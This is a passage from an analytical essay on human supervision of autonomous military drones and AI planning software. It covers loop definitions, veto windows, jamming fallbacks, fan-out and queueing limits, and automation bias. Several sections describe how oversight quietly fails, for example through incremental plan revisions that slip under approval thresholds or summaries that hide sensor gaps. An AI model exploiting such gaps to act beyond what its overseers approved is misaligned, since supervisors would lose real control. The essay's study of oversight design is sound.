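The match is inexact in several places. Some guided missiles count as semi-autonomous because a person picks the target, even though the missile then guides itself. That person is in the loop when choosing the target but may have no way to abort the strike if a fishing boat sails into the missile's path.

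A person can also approve a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, the drones might search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original group. Nobody would have approved those identifications, and the Pentagon doesn't specify how narrowly an operator must define a group.

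"Autonomous" is ambiguous too. The Pentagon's term also includes weapons that a person supervises (Human Rights Watch, 2013), so readers can't tell from the word alone whether anybody is supervising the weapon. The Pentagon revised its definition in 2023 and dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the new text defines an operator as a person (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

Finally, a weapon may be used with less autonomy than it is capable of. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Just Security reports that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to decide whether to attack. On that account, the military was using management by consent with a drone built for management by exception. A change of policy could reverse this without new hardware.

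None of these categories covers planning software. The Pentagon's directive excludes unarmed craft and systems that aren't weapons, so it would not apply to drones A and B. Drone C would count as semi-autonomous, because the officer selects its target. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit. Yet the planning software determines which boats drone C visits, and therefore which boats the officer has to consider shooting at.

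### What a supervisor needs

Suppose the planner sends drone A to circle low over a fishing boat. A fisherman on board is badly hurt, and a rescue helicopter is coming to lift him off. The officer needs to move the drone out of the helicopter's way. She can do this only if six conditions hold, and any one can fail while the other five hold.

She has to see the relevant facts. If the coastguard announces the helicopter on a radio channel that her headquarters doesn't monitor, her map shows the drone carrying out its task but not the helicopter.

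The supervisor has to understand what she sees. The map might show the helicopter and label the drone's task "pattern 4", but she will miss the danger unless she knows that pattern 4 means circling at the height where the helicopter will hover. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that supervisors need to know which interventions are available and what each would do. If she doesn't know whether "cancel" sends the drone up, down or home, she may be right to hesitate.

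She needs enough time. In general:

time to notice + understand + decide + send the command < time until the harm can't be undone

If these steps take 15, 20, 10 and 5 seconds, she needs 50 seconds. If the helicopter arrives in 40, she is too late, even with an excellent display.

She needs the authority to interrupt an inspection. If only her superior has it and he is in another room, she can only watch. Formal authority may not be enough either, if her superiors reprimand her each time she interrupts a task that turns out to be harmless.

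The operator needs a working way to intervene. Her command has to reach the drone, and the drone has to obey it even during an automatic manoeuvre.

Lastly, the drone needs a safe fallback. A car can usually pull over, but a drone that cuts its engines could fall onto the fishing boat, and one that keeps circling stays in the helicopter's path. The safe response here is to climb away to a point where no other aircraft will be, and someone has to choose that point in advance. The Pentagon has a similar rule for weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time, area and other limits must break it off or get further input from the operator.

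*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list of four conditions. Two are causal power, meaning the ability to change the outcome, and epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation. The other two, self-control and fitting intentions, concern the supervisor as a person. An officer who is falling asleep, or who doesn't care what happens to fishermen, could have everything in the helicopter example and still fail.

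The conditions may also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. These results describe how people felt, not how well they supervised. But if officers who cannot change anything also feel they know less, taking away their authority could make them less inclined to look closely.

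### A veto, a lost link, forty revisions and a summary

Many systems that meet the definition of "on the loop" fail one of these conditions in practice, often because of details a buyer might overlook.

With a ten-second veto, the planner displays a message that it will send drone C to a fishing boat, and does so after ten seconds unless the officer objects. If she objects but takes 17 seconds to notice the message, look at the map, decide and respond, the drone will have flown in the wrong direction for seven seconds. Calling it back brings the total delay to about 14 seconds, which hardly matters on a nine-minute flight.

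If the planner could also fire after a ten-second veto window, and she again took 17 seconds to object, her objection would come seven seconds after the shot. She would be supervising the flight but not the shooting, even though the countdown is the same for both. Her oversight depends on being able to respond before the harm becomes irreversible. A log entry of "no objection" would not show afterwards whether she could, because it might mean that she agreed, that she was reading another message or that her screen had frozen.

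Now suppose raiders jam the link to shore in the third hour. The drones can still reach one another, so they keep dividing the work by auction, but the officer is no longer on the loop. She is out of it. The raiders' jamming would remove the drones if they landed in response, or the officer's supervision if they carried on exactly as before. A better fallback keeps one drone over the crew and suspends close inspections of fishing boats. Drone C can't fire because no order can reach it. This protects the fishermen, but the crew could die as a result, and anyone who requires consent for shots has to accept that risk.

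In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but Just Security reports that the drones could adjust their flight, identify targets and detonate even after losing the radio signal. The operators' approval therefore had to cover anything the drones did after losing contact.

A partial failure can be harder to notice. If video still arrives from the drones but commands no longer reach them, the officer's screen looks normal and she may not realise that she can no longer intervene. A display could reveal this by showing how long ago each drone last acknowledged a command.

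If the officer approves a plan once and the planner then revises it forty times, she is in the loop for the original and on the loop for the revisions, provided she sees them. Her headquarters might set the planner to seek approval only for large changes, such as moving a patrol by more than 200 metres. But if each revision moves the patrol 100 metres further from the ship, none needs approval, and after forty revisions the patrol is four kilometres further out than she approved. The planner should therefore compare each revision with the plan she approved, not with the previous revision.

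Programmers also have to decide where to put approvals for coding agents, which plan and then act. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found a human approval step in 36% of the agent set-ups it examined, mostly before destructive, financial or external actions. It argues for this placement because people trust plausible plans too readily, so approving the plan offers little protection. The figure doesn't measure whether these approval steps work. Still, the reasoning applies well to the drones, because approving the whole plan at the start tells the officer little about the one step in hour five that she can't undo.

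The last case is a supervisor who sees only the machine's summary. Her screen reads "North: searched, no contacts." Drone B flew the whole search pattern, but its sensor picked up only cloud. She has time, authority, a good link and a drone that would respond to her commands, so she is on the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but nothing on her screen gives her a reason to intervene. Reading the summary more closely wouldn't reveal the problem, but calling the ship might, because the crew can see the cloud from the bridge.

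Long use of the planner can also weaken the officer's independent judgement. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who can overrule a hospital warning system but has used it for so long that it has shaped the doctor's own sense of which patients are in danger. Similarly, after a year with the planner, the officer may no longer wonder what "searched" means. Baum and Laux suggest, as one remedy, a second overseer outside the daily operation who reviews patterns across many decisions.

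### The case for staying on the loop

Management by consent is safe when the officer doesn't respond, so a headquarters might want it for everything, but the best argument against doing so is delay. If the planner revises its assignments forty times and the officer takes two minutes to approve each change, the drones spend up to 80 minutes of the six-hour mission following outdated assignments. With management by exception, the drones act on each change at once, and the officer can call back the few whose new assignments she disagrees with.

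Scale is another reason, because one person cannot fly thirty drones by hand. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker, then responsible for the Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, said that people could not keep physically flying each Predator and Reaper. He wanted one pilot in charge of a fleet of small, largely autonomous drones, with a human still deciding on airstrikes. The Air Force's 2009 plan had expected that letting crews control several aircraft at once would cut the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40%. How many drones one person can pay attention to is a separate question.

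The third argument is that communications can fail. The same Air Force plan acknowledges that no link is ever guaranteed. If a planner needs approval for every change, it cannot update its last approved plan once the link fails, and an attack may be most likely at that moment.

Management by exception can protect better than management by consent. Baum and Laux point out that someone who clicks "approve" every time without thinking is formally in the loop but oversees nothing. A trained supervisor freed from routine approvals might catch more errors, depending on how she uses the time.

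*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews in which nearly everyone described human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a gradual move to on the loop as confidence grew. The exception to this expected move was a defence surveillance project in a country whose law requires human responsibility for lethal autonomous decisions, which the interviewers took to rule out on-the-loop operation. Such a law needn't rule out a planner that moves unarmed drones, if the decision to fire stays separate.

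Speed and scale are strong reasons to put people on the loop for decisions they can reverse, such as where a drone flies. They are weaker reasons for decisions that nobody can reverse, except where waiting is deadly, as it may be when a missile is three minutes away. The communications argument instead supports letting drones act unsupervised for a while, within limits that somebody has set beforehand, because a supervisor without a link is not on the loop.

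### What the word "loop" hides

Some critics would drop the "loop" vocabulary altogether. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that a control loop is a poor metaphor for systems that make decisions. In Sheridan's diagrams, signals run from sensors to motors and back, and a person can join the circuit. According to the paper, decision systems have no such return path, so describing a person as in or on the loop gives little information about what that person controls.

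The criticism applies to a program that drafts a plan for a headquarters and gets no feedback on whether the plan worked. It applies less well to the drones, since their cameras show the results of each move. But the drones have several loops. An autopilot corrects the flight path many times a second, the planner changes assignments every few minutes, and the officer may reconsider the goal once an hour. She could be on the loop for the assignments without being able to change the goal. A seller could also call her on the loop if her only control were a button that grounds all three drones.

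The usual labels can also mislead in the other direction. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) prefers "AI in the loop" for systems in which people make the decisions and software only informs them. That term would suit the decision support tools that staffs use. It would also change how to test them, because success would be measured by how well the staff decides with the tool rather than how often the tool alone is right.

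Baum and Laux keep the familiar terms but define them by cause and effect instead of position. This solves much of the problem, as long as people apply the terms to one decision at a time. A buyer learns more from a list that states, for each of the planner's decisions, what happens if the officer stays silent, how long she has to object and what the drone does if the link fails.

### Command through purpose and limits

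Alternatively, the officer can control the conditions under which the planner decides, instead of its individual decisions. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement and still count it as being on the loop. An officer who sets limits in this way has to judge whether every assignment the planner is free to make would be acceptable, rather than whether each assignment it has made was acceptable.

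This resembles mission command, with software in the place of a subordinate. The Air Force suggested something similar in 2009, when it wrote that commanders must be able to set a system's level of autonomy by type or phase of mission, just as they set rules of engagement for their personnel. For the drifting ship, the officer's order to the planner might read:

- Keep the crew alive until the tug arrives, wherever the crew is.
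- Assign drones A and B to any search or inspection without asking.
- Ask before sending drone C towards a fishing boat, or before leaving the crew with no drone overhead.
- Never fly below 100 metres over a fishing boat, and never fire without the officer's order.
- If the link fails, or if the officer doesn't renew this order after half an hour, keep one drone over the crew and land the others on deck.

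The order combines all the arrangements. It puts her in the loop for drone C's riskier flights and any shot, and on the loop for most of the searching. It also specifies what the drones do when she is out of the loop. Unlike a veto window, it works during jamming because the drones already carry the limits.

Baum and Laux distinguish such limits from ordinary design by requiring that they concern a particular deployment and that the person can inspect the results and revise the limits. If programmers fixed the 100-metre rule at the factory and the officer can't change it, it may be a good safety feature, but it isn't an exercise of her command.

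The method's weakness is that limits written in advance can fail in situations nobody imagined. The last line of the order requires a deck to land on, so if the ship sinks, two of the drones can't carry out their instructions, and the link may have failed by then too. Limits can also conflict. If the crew's lifeboat drifts in among the fishing boats under low cloud, a drone might have to choose between staying above 100 metres and keeping the crew in sight. A human pilot would probably go lower, and a language model might too, but a planner that treats the limit as absolute would lose sight of the lifeboat.

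For this reason, limits can't fully replace a supervisor who watches what is happening, but they do change what she focuses on. If she must renew the order every half hour, she reviews it eleven times before the tug arrives, instead of approving forty flights separately. Each review is harder than approving one flight, because she has to consider what the planner might do next as well as what it has just done.

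## How many decisions one supervisor can check

How much one person can supervise depends mainly on how often the machines need attention and for how long. Each review, alert and correction takes time, and planning software can easily create more of this work than an officer can handle. In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, the software made ten plans in about eight seconds. If an officer needed 45 seconds to check each plan, checking all ten would take seven and a half minutes.

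### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can run the "fan-out". The usual formula is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working acceptably again. Together they determine the fan-out, which is the number of vehicles one person can supervise. If each drone can work unattended for 240 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of an officer's attention, the fan-out is 240 ÷ 40 + 1 = 7, because the officer has time to deal with six other drones while one flies by itself. A car's neglect time is close to zero, so nobody can drive two cars at once.

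Drones often have to wait for the operator's attention, so *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds waiting time to interaction time. With 20 seconds of waiting per interaction, the fan-out falls to 240 ÷ 60 + 1 = 5.

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list the assumptions behind the original formula. It assumes that drones are identical and independent, and that they need attention one at a time and get it immediately. It also assumes that the operator is never idle while a drone needs her and always attends to the right one. Real operators fall short of these conditions, and each shortfall adds delay, so seven is an upper limit. Five is also an upper limit, because the 20 seconds don't cover every possible delay. An officer could exceed either number only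 by handling several drones at once, for example with a single order that moves them all.

Both times in the formula are also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first estimated neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The estimates were much too long, because people who saw a robot heading for a dead end redirected it early, and people who didn't trust a robot gave it shorter tasks. Interaction time probably grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to look over all of them to decide which needs help next, and then remember what that one was doing. The officer might need 40 seconds for each drone when she has three and 60 seconds when she has seven.

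### Plan changes as a queue

Fan-out counts vehicles, but much of the officer's work is checking changes to a plan. Suppose she next uses twenty drones to protect a convoy. The planner makes 60 changes an hour, and she needs 45 seconds to check each one. The checks take 2,700 seconds of every hour, or 75% of her time.

At 90 changes an hour, she would need 4,050 seconds to check them all, or about 112% of an hour. She can check only 80, so if the planner proceeds without her, ten changes an hour go unchecked. If it waits, the backlog grows by ten an hour, reaching 60 changes after six hours, and she will not get to the newest one for 45 minutes.

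She could also keep up by checking faster. At 30 seconds each, 90 changes again take 75% of her time, and the log lists them all as checked. But she may have saved the 15 seconds per change by no longer comparing each drone's sensor with the weather.

Delays become serious well before her workload reaches 100%. If the 60 changes came exactly a minute apart, she would finish each one 15 seconds before the next arrived. But a single radar contact may lead the planner to reassign five drones at once, and then she can't start on the fifth change for three minutes. She can't use the quiet minutes before the contact to get ahead, because the planner hasn't proposed those changes yet.

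Changes that arrive at random also bunch up by chance. If each check takes the same time, queueing theory gives:

average wait = time per check × *b* ÷ (2 × (1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of time she is busy. With 45 seconds per check, the results are:

| Changes per hour | Share of her time | Average wait before she starts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 50% | 23 seconds |
| 60 | 75% | 68 seconds |
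| 72 | 90% | 3 minutes 23 seconds |
| 76 | 95% | 7 minutes 8 seconds |

Going from 60 to 76 changes an hour gives the supervisor about a quarter more work but makes the average wait six times as long. Real waits would probably be even longer, because changes with a common cause arrive together and some checks take longer than others.

If the planner sends a drone to a fishing boat two minutes away, a 68-second wait and a 45-second check leave the officer seven seconds to call the drone back. At 72 changes an hour, the drone would usually arrive before she had looked at the change.

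Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. For the officer, that limit is 56 changes an hour. Seven drones at 40 seconds each fill all 280 seconds of the cycle, so the same limit would cut the fan-out from seven to just under five, even without any waiting time. Performance may fall partly because tasks queue, and probably also because busy operators stop looking for problems that no alert has pointed out.

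### What operators managed in experiments

The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that can switch targets in flight. In a simulation, 42 Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 of these missiles and redirected them when necessary. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, put the limit at about twelve for missiles that flew and navigated themselves. This number is rough, and a separate experiment with 42 students and the same three missile loads did not confirm earlier estimates of the limit.

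The Navy operators also had a chat window, in which a simulated superior asked questions such as how many targets had been destroyed. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) reports that trainers repeatedly told them chat was their least important task. Many still answered every question before turning to an urgent redirection. Those who were still chatting ten seconds after an urgent alert tended to score worse overall. The correlation was modest, at about −0.29, and Cummings treats the analysis as exploratory. The finding still suggests that telling supervisors what matters most isn't enough to keep less important messages from distracting them.

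Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with twelve people, mostly officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each participant used one of four displays. One listed the schedule as a table, and another drew it as a timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods and advice on how to avoid them. With the fourth, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Each person worked through a half-hour session with seven events that required replanning and another with thirteen.

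Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, 82 seconds while the operator worked on their problem, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed help. This last kind of wait made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into their formula, the predicted number of drones per person in the busier sessions fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. Even with the most automated display, where operators only had to veto, it fell by 36%.

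The display with warnings and advice did surprisingly badly. Its users kept rearranging the schedule to remove predicted busy periods, which sometimes created new ones, and they lost track of the drones while doing so. Only three people used each display, so the ranking of the four is weak evidence. The finding that much of the waiting came from unnoticed problems is more convincing, because the share was large in both kinds of session. But the researchers inferred that share from periods when an operator did nothing about a problem, so they may have counted some operators as unaware when they were thinking.

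If the result holds more widely, the queue calculation leaves out the largest delay, which is the time before anyone notices that a drone has a fault. The calculation counts time only from when a change reaches the officer's list, and a drone with an unnoticed fault isn't on that list.

A better display can shorten both kinds of delay. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) studied five reserve soldiers with years of experience operating military drones. The soldiers first monitored the condition of five drones one screen at a time, comparing each reading with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took five minutes, and tracing a fault to its source took 13. The researchers then put all the drones on one screen and marked abnormal readings. The time per drone fell to two minutes, the soldiers spotted most faults within about five seconds,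 and monitoring ten drones instead of five didn't slow them down.

After further improvements, one soldier could monitor up to 15 drones efficiently. When the soldiers had to manage the drones' missions and cameras as well, the limit was three. The results of these experiments vary mainly because the operators were doing different jobs:

| The person's job | Vehicles per person | Source |
|---|---:|---|
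| Monitoring the condition of drones | Up to 15 | Porat and colleagues |
| Redirecting missiles that navigate by themselves | Up to 12 | Cummings, Bruni and colleagues |
| Attacking air defences with combat drones | About 5 | Cummings, Bruni and colleagues |
| Managing missions and cameras | Up to 3 | Porat and colleagues |

A seller could truthfully use the first row to advertise "one operator, fifteen drones" to a headquarters that needs the work in the last row. The officer guarding the drifting ship has three drones, which is a light load if she only watches for faults but may be her limit if she also directs every camera.

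Most of these figures come from older planners, which revised their plans far less often than current software can. Newer work has concentrated on the display. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) describes a German Aerospace Center design for a fighter pilot directing four drones from the cockpit. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) shows the same kind of display with eight drones. The display puts the current plan beside two alternatives, with an expected success rate and risk level for each, and colours an icon yellow or red when something is off target. German Air Force pilots liked the layout in a workshop, but neither paper measures how many plans a pilot can check while flying a fighter. The display might well reduce the 45 seconds to 20, but it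 could also lead pilots to think they had checked a plan when they had only looked at its colours.

### Quiet watches and sudden calls

Too little work also causes problems. People who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them over time, often within the first half hour. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency can reduce a supervisor's grasp of the situation, just as overload can.

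Careful checking is harder to sustain when the software is reliable. Suppose the software makes two changes an hour and one change in 200 is a serious mistake. An officer who stands six-hour watches will come across a serious mistake about once in 17 watches. On most of the other watches, careful checking will have made no difference, and she will find it hard to check as carefully on the next one.

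When something goes wrong, the supervisor can't help until she knows where the drones are, what the plan was meant to achieve and which of its assumptions failed. Human factors researchers call this situation awareness, which consists of noticing what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. If she has been watching the map, she may still have the first part. She could know exactly where drone A is without knowing why the planner sent it there.

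To test how automation affects this catching up, researchers gave part of a navigation task to an expert system, a program that applies written rules. When the program failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Those who had kept more control over the task beforehand lost less awareness. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that people process information more passively when a machine makes the choices.

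Longer neglect time, the usual argument for better automation, lets each person run more vehicles only if it grows by a larger factor than the time needed to handle each problem. Suppose an upgrade triples a drone's neglect time from 240 to 720 seconds, but the officer now takes 120 seconds to catch up and fix a problem instead of 40. The fan-out is 720 ÷ 120 + 1 = 7, the same as before. The upgrade may still be worthwhile because the drones need help less often, but she can't safely take on more of them.

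Keeping the officer busy doesn't necessarily keep her aware. The participants who lost track of their drones were busy, but their attention was on rearranging the schedule. A more promising task would be for her to predict, every half hour, where the boats and drones will be ten minutes later, and then check her prediction against the map. This would take a minute or two and would show her when she had lost track of them.

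### Reducing the load

**Grouping.** The officer can check related changes together, or direct a team of drones instead of each drone. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants found three drones fairly manageable and more than six harder. One reason is that drones affect one another, and the number of pairs to keep apart rises from three with three drones to 15 with six. Software that managed drones as teams took over some of this work and let people stay on the loop. For the convoy, if 90 changes form 30 groups of three and each group takes 75 seconds to check, the officer's load drops from 112% to 62%. But she then spends 25 seconds on each change instead of 45, and is more likely to miss one that differs from the other two in its group. Wrongly approving a group also sends three drones to the wrong place.

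If five changes arrive together and the last one sends the armed drone towards a fishing boat, a supervisor who checks them in order of arrival won't reach that one for three minutes. If she checks the most serious first, she can start on it at once. Nehme and Cummings point out that the order also affects how much time a person loses switching between different kinds of task, such as from a weapon to a camera and back.

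At 90 changes an hour, ranking means that the ten the supervisor never reaches are always the lowest-ranked. If the planner does the ranking and misunderstands the situation, it may put the most dangerous change at the bottom. She can guard against this by checking a few low-ranked changes at random. If the planner ranks 15 of the 90 as serious and she checks all of those plus one in ten of the rest, she is busy for about 28% of the hour. She will catch only about a tenth of the serious changes mistakenly ranked low, but over many missions that may be enough to reveal a pattern in the planner's errors.

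**Approving limits instead of actions.** In the German fighter design, the software tracks measures such as risk and available resources, and offers new plans when one of them moves outside preset bounds. The pilots asked for a quick way to enter rules, such as keeping half the drones within a certain distance of their own aircraft. They also wanted the drones to fly as independently as possible. This could remove most individual checks, but the officer would no longer know what each drone is about to do, and she would rely on the planner's own measurements to warn her. If the planner counts the sea under the cloud as searched, its risk estimate stays within bounds and she gets no warning.

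In an experiment with 30 people who directed simulated unmanned vehicles, those who could give the planner several goals at once changed its settings less often and had more attention to spare. Restricting people to one goal at a time improved results on that goal, such as finding new targets, but led to some breaches of the rules of engagement.

If two officers split the 90 changes and each spends ten extra seconds per change on coordination, both are busy 69% of the time. Porat and colleagues found that teams generally did better than one operator with the same number of vehicles. A single operator did better when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because the team then had to spend effort coordinating. A second officer also costs money and needs training.

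In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) varied how often software prompted operators to consider a new plan. Rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole network of vehicles perform worse. Operators who ignored the prompts and frequently requested new plans also added to their own workload, so slowing the planner won't help operators who keep doing this.

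The planner could instead hold its changes and present them to the supervisor every five minutes. If it has revised its plan for drone A three times in that period, she only needs to check the last version. If this reduces 90 changes to 50, her load is about 62%. However, a change would wait two and a half minutes on average before she sees it, which is tolerable for a patrol route but not when two fast boats are heading for a ship. A headquarters would need to let urgent changes through, so it would again have to rank them.

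Letting supervisors choose how often the software prompts them gives them only partial control over their pace. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), most operators adjusted the rate of prompts when allowed to, but the starting rate still influenced the rates they chose. Whoever sets the default therefore has some influence over how fast a supervisor works during a mission.

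ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes a minimum of five seconds before lethal decisions about people or vehicles, with exceptions for systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells. Five seconds may be enough for the officer to stop an attack she already knows is wrong, but it is far too short for a 45-second check. The minimum also doesn't reduce the number of decisions. If five attacks reach her screen together, each with its own five-second countdown, all five will go ahead before she has finished checking the first.

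## The unreliable machine teammate

Even with time to check every plan, the officer has to decide how far to rely on the software that wrote it. Armed forces often call such software a teammate, and the word matters because people tend to give teammates the benefit of the doubt.

### Teammate or tool

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines human-machine teaming as a partnership in which people and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. Each side also needs some idea of what the other will do, which researchers call a shared mental model. One part of this model covers the task's goals and procedures, and the other covers members' roles and what they can expect of one another. Teammates must also take direction, so that one can change another's task midway.

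The drone planner partly fits this description. The officer can redirect it at any time, and its goal matched hers until the crew took to the lifeboat. It is weakest on prediction, because it has no data on what she is about to do, although after a few missions she can guess how it will respond to a new radar contact. If she intends to move drone A over the lifeboat in five minutes, the planner may meanwhile send A the other way.

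The word "teammate" also suggests qualities that software lacks. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, warn that someone who imagines a rescue robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, misunderstands the simple routines it runs. A human colleague who plans searches well will probably also mention that a sensor can't see through cloud, but a software planner's skill with fuel schedules is no evidence that it can handle weather. A human whose plan harms a fisherman has to live with it and may face a court martial, so people have a reason to be careful that programs lack.

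The word "teammate" is useful to engineers because it leads them to test how well the officer and the planner work together, when they might otherwise test only the planner. For the officer on watch, "tool" is probably a safer word.

### Reliability, predictability and honesty

Webb and Hunt divide trust into capability, predictability and integrity. Integrity is their term for the moral side of trust, and its nearest equivalent in planning software is accurate reporting of uncertainty. Two planners can be equally reliable on average and still need very different amounts of supervision.

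Suppose three planners each make 1,000 plans, of which 30 are bad, and the officer needs 45 seconds to check a plan:

| How the planner fails | Where the 30 bad plans are | What she should check | Time |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Only in cloudy weather | Among 100 plans made for cloudy weather | Those 100 | 75 minutes |
| At random, without warning | Anywhere | All 1,000 | 12.5 hours |
| At random, but it marks doubtful plans | 27 among 60 marked plans, 3 elsewhere | The 60, and a sample of the rest | 45 minutes or more |

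All three planners are 97% reliable. A buyer who sees only that figure could choose the one that takes twelve hours to check.

A planner's confidence figures have to meet two standards. About nine in ten of the plans it marks 90% certain should turn out to be good, and good plans should generally get higher figures than bad ones. If 97% of its plans were good and it marked every plan "97% certain", the figures would be right on average but wouldn't help the officer choose which plans to check.

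Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as much as its performance on the task warrants. The officer might rightly trust the same planner with fuel and distrust it in cloud, so the amount of trust she reports is not enough to judge whether it is calibrated. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) describes a computer simulation, with no human participants, in which the scenario with unreliable robots produced the highest trust score, 73.2, and the lowest rate of task success, 33.4%. Both figures follow from the simulation's assumptions about how trust grows, so they show that such a mismatch is possible but not how often it happens in real crews.

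### Relying too much and too little

An alarm can fail by missing a real threat or by going off without one. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but adds false alarms. When threats are rare, false alarms soon outnumber real ones. Suppose 1,000 boats pass a ship and five carry raiders. If the software raises an alarm for four of the five and for 5% of the other 995, the officer gets about 54 alarms, of which four are real. She may reasonably start to answer them more slowly.

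A false alarm interrupts the operator, so she learns about it, but a miss produces no message. She will therefore tend to have a better idea of how often the software raises false alarms than of how often it misses something.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call these errors of commission and errors of omission. If the planner labels a fishing boat a raider and the officer sends the armed drone, she makes an error of commission. If raiders approach and she does nothing because the planner gave no alert, she makes an error of omission.

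A long run of success also makes people complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Better software may still lead to fewer accidents overall because it makes fewer mistakes, even though people catch a smaller share of them.

The opposite error is to reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. It often follows a visible failure. After the planner sends drone B into cloud once, the officer might assign B by hand for the rest of the week, even on clear days when the planner would do better. The consequences can be just as serious. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian,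 but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### What experiments have found

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments on imperfect alarms and diagnostic aids. People did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. Reliability also mattered more when people were busy, probably because they then depended more on the aid. The 70% figure is a rough average and doesn't transfer directly to automated planners. A planner supplies a finished answer, which may be harder to question than an alarm that leaves the person to work out what to do.

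Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

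People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after its advice. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to know its limits.

The curve measures how readily people changed their minds, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a low rate isn't necessarily good. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the expert end of the curve is based on few people. The finding is still a reason to avoid a one-hour introduction to a new planner, which could move officers from the cautious end of the curve to its peak.

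In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

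The cadets' training may explain this, but the study can't establish that it does. Kahn and colleagues surveyed the two groups three years apart, and the cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for skill should remove some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

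The reported finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials is doubtful. If accurate, it would make aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but their totals of 1,592 and 516 trials are about what one would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. If so, many people recorded as rejecting correct advice had already given the right answer.

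The experiment also tested only errors of commission. Omissions may matter more for planning software, because they made up six in ten failures when language models analysed staff documents.

### A thousand plans

Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans and 3% of them are bad, which makes 30 bad plans and 970 good ones. The officer checks them all and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. The results depend on how many of the bad ones she catches:

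| | She catches 60% | She catches 30% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bad plans stopped | 18 | 9 |
| Bad plans let through | 12 | 21 |
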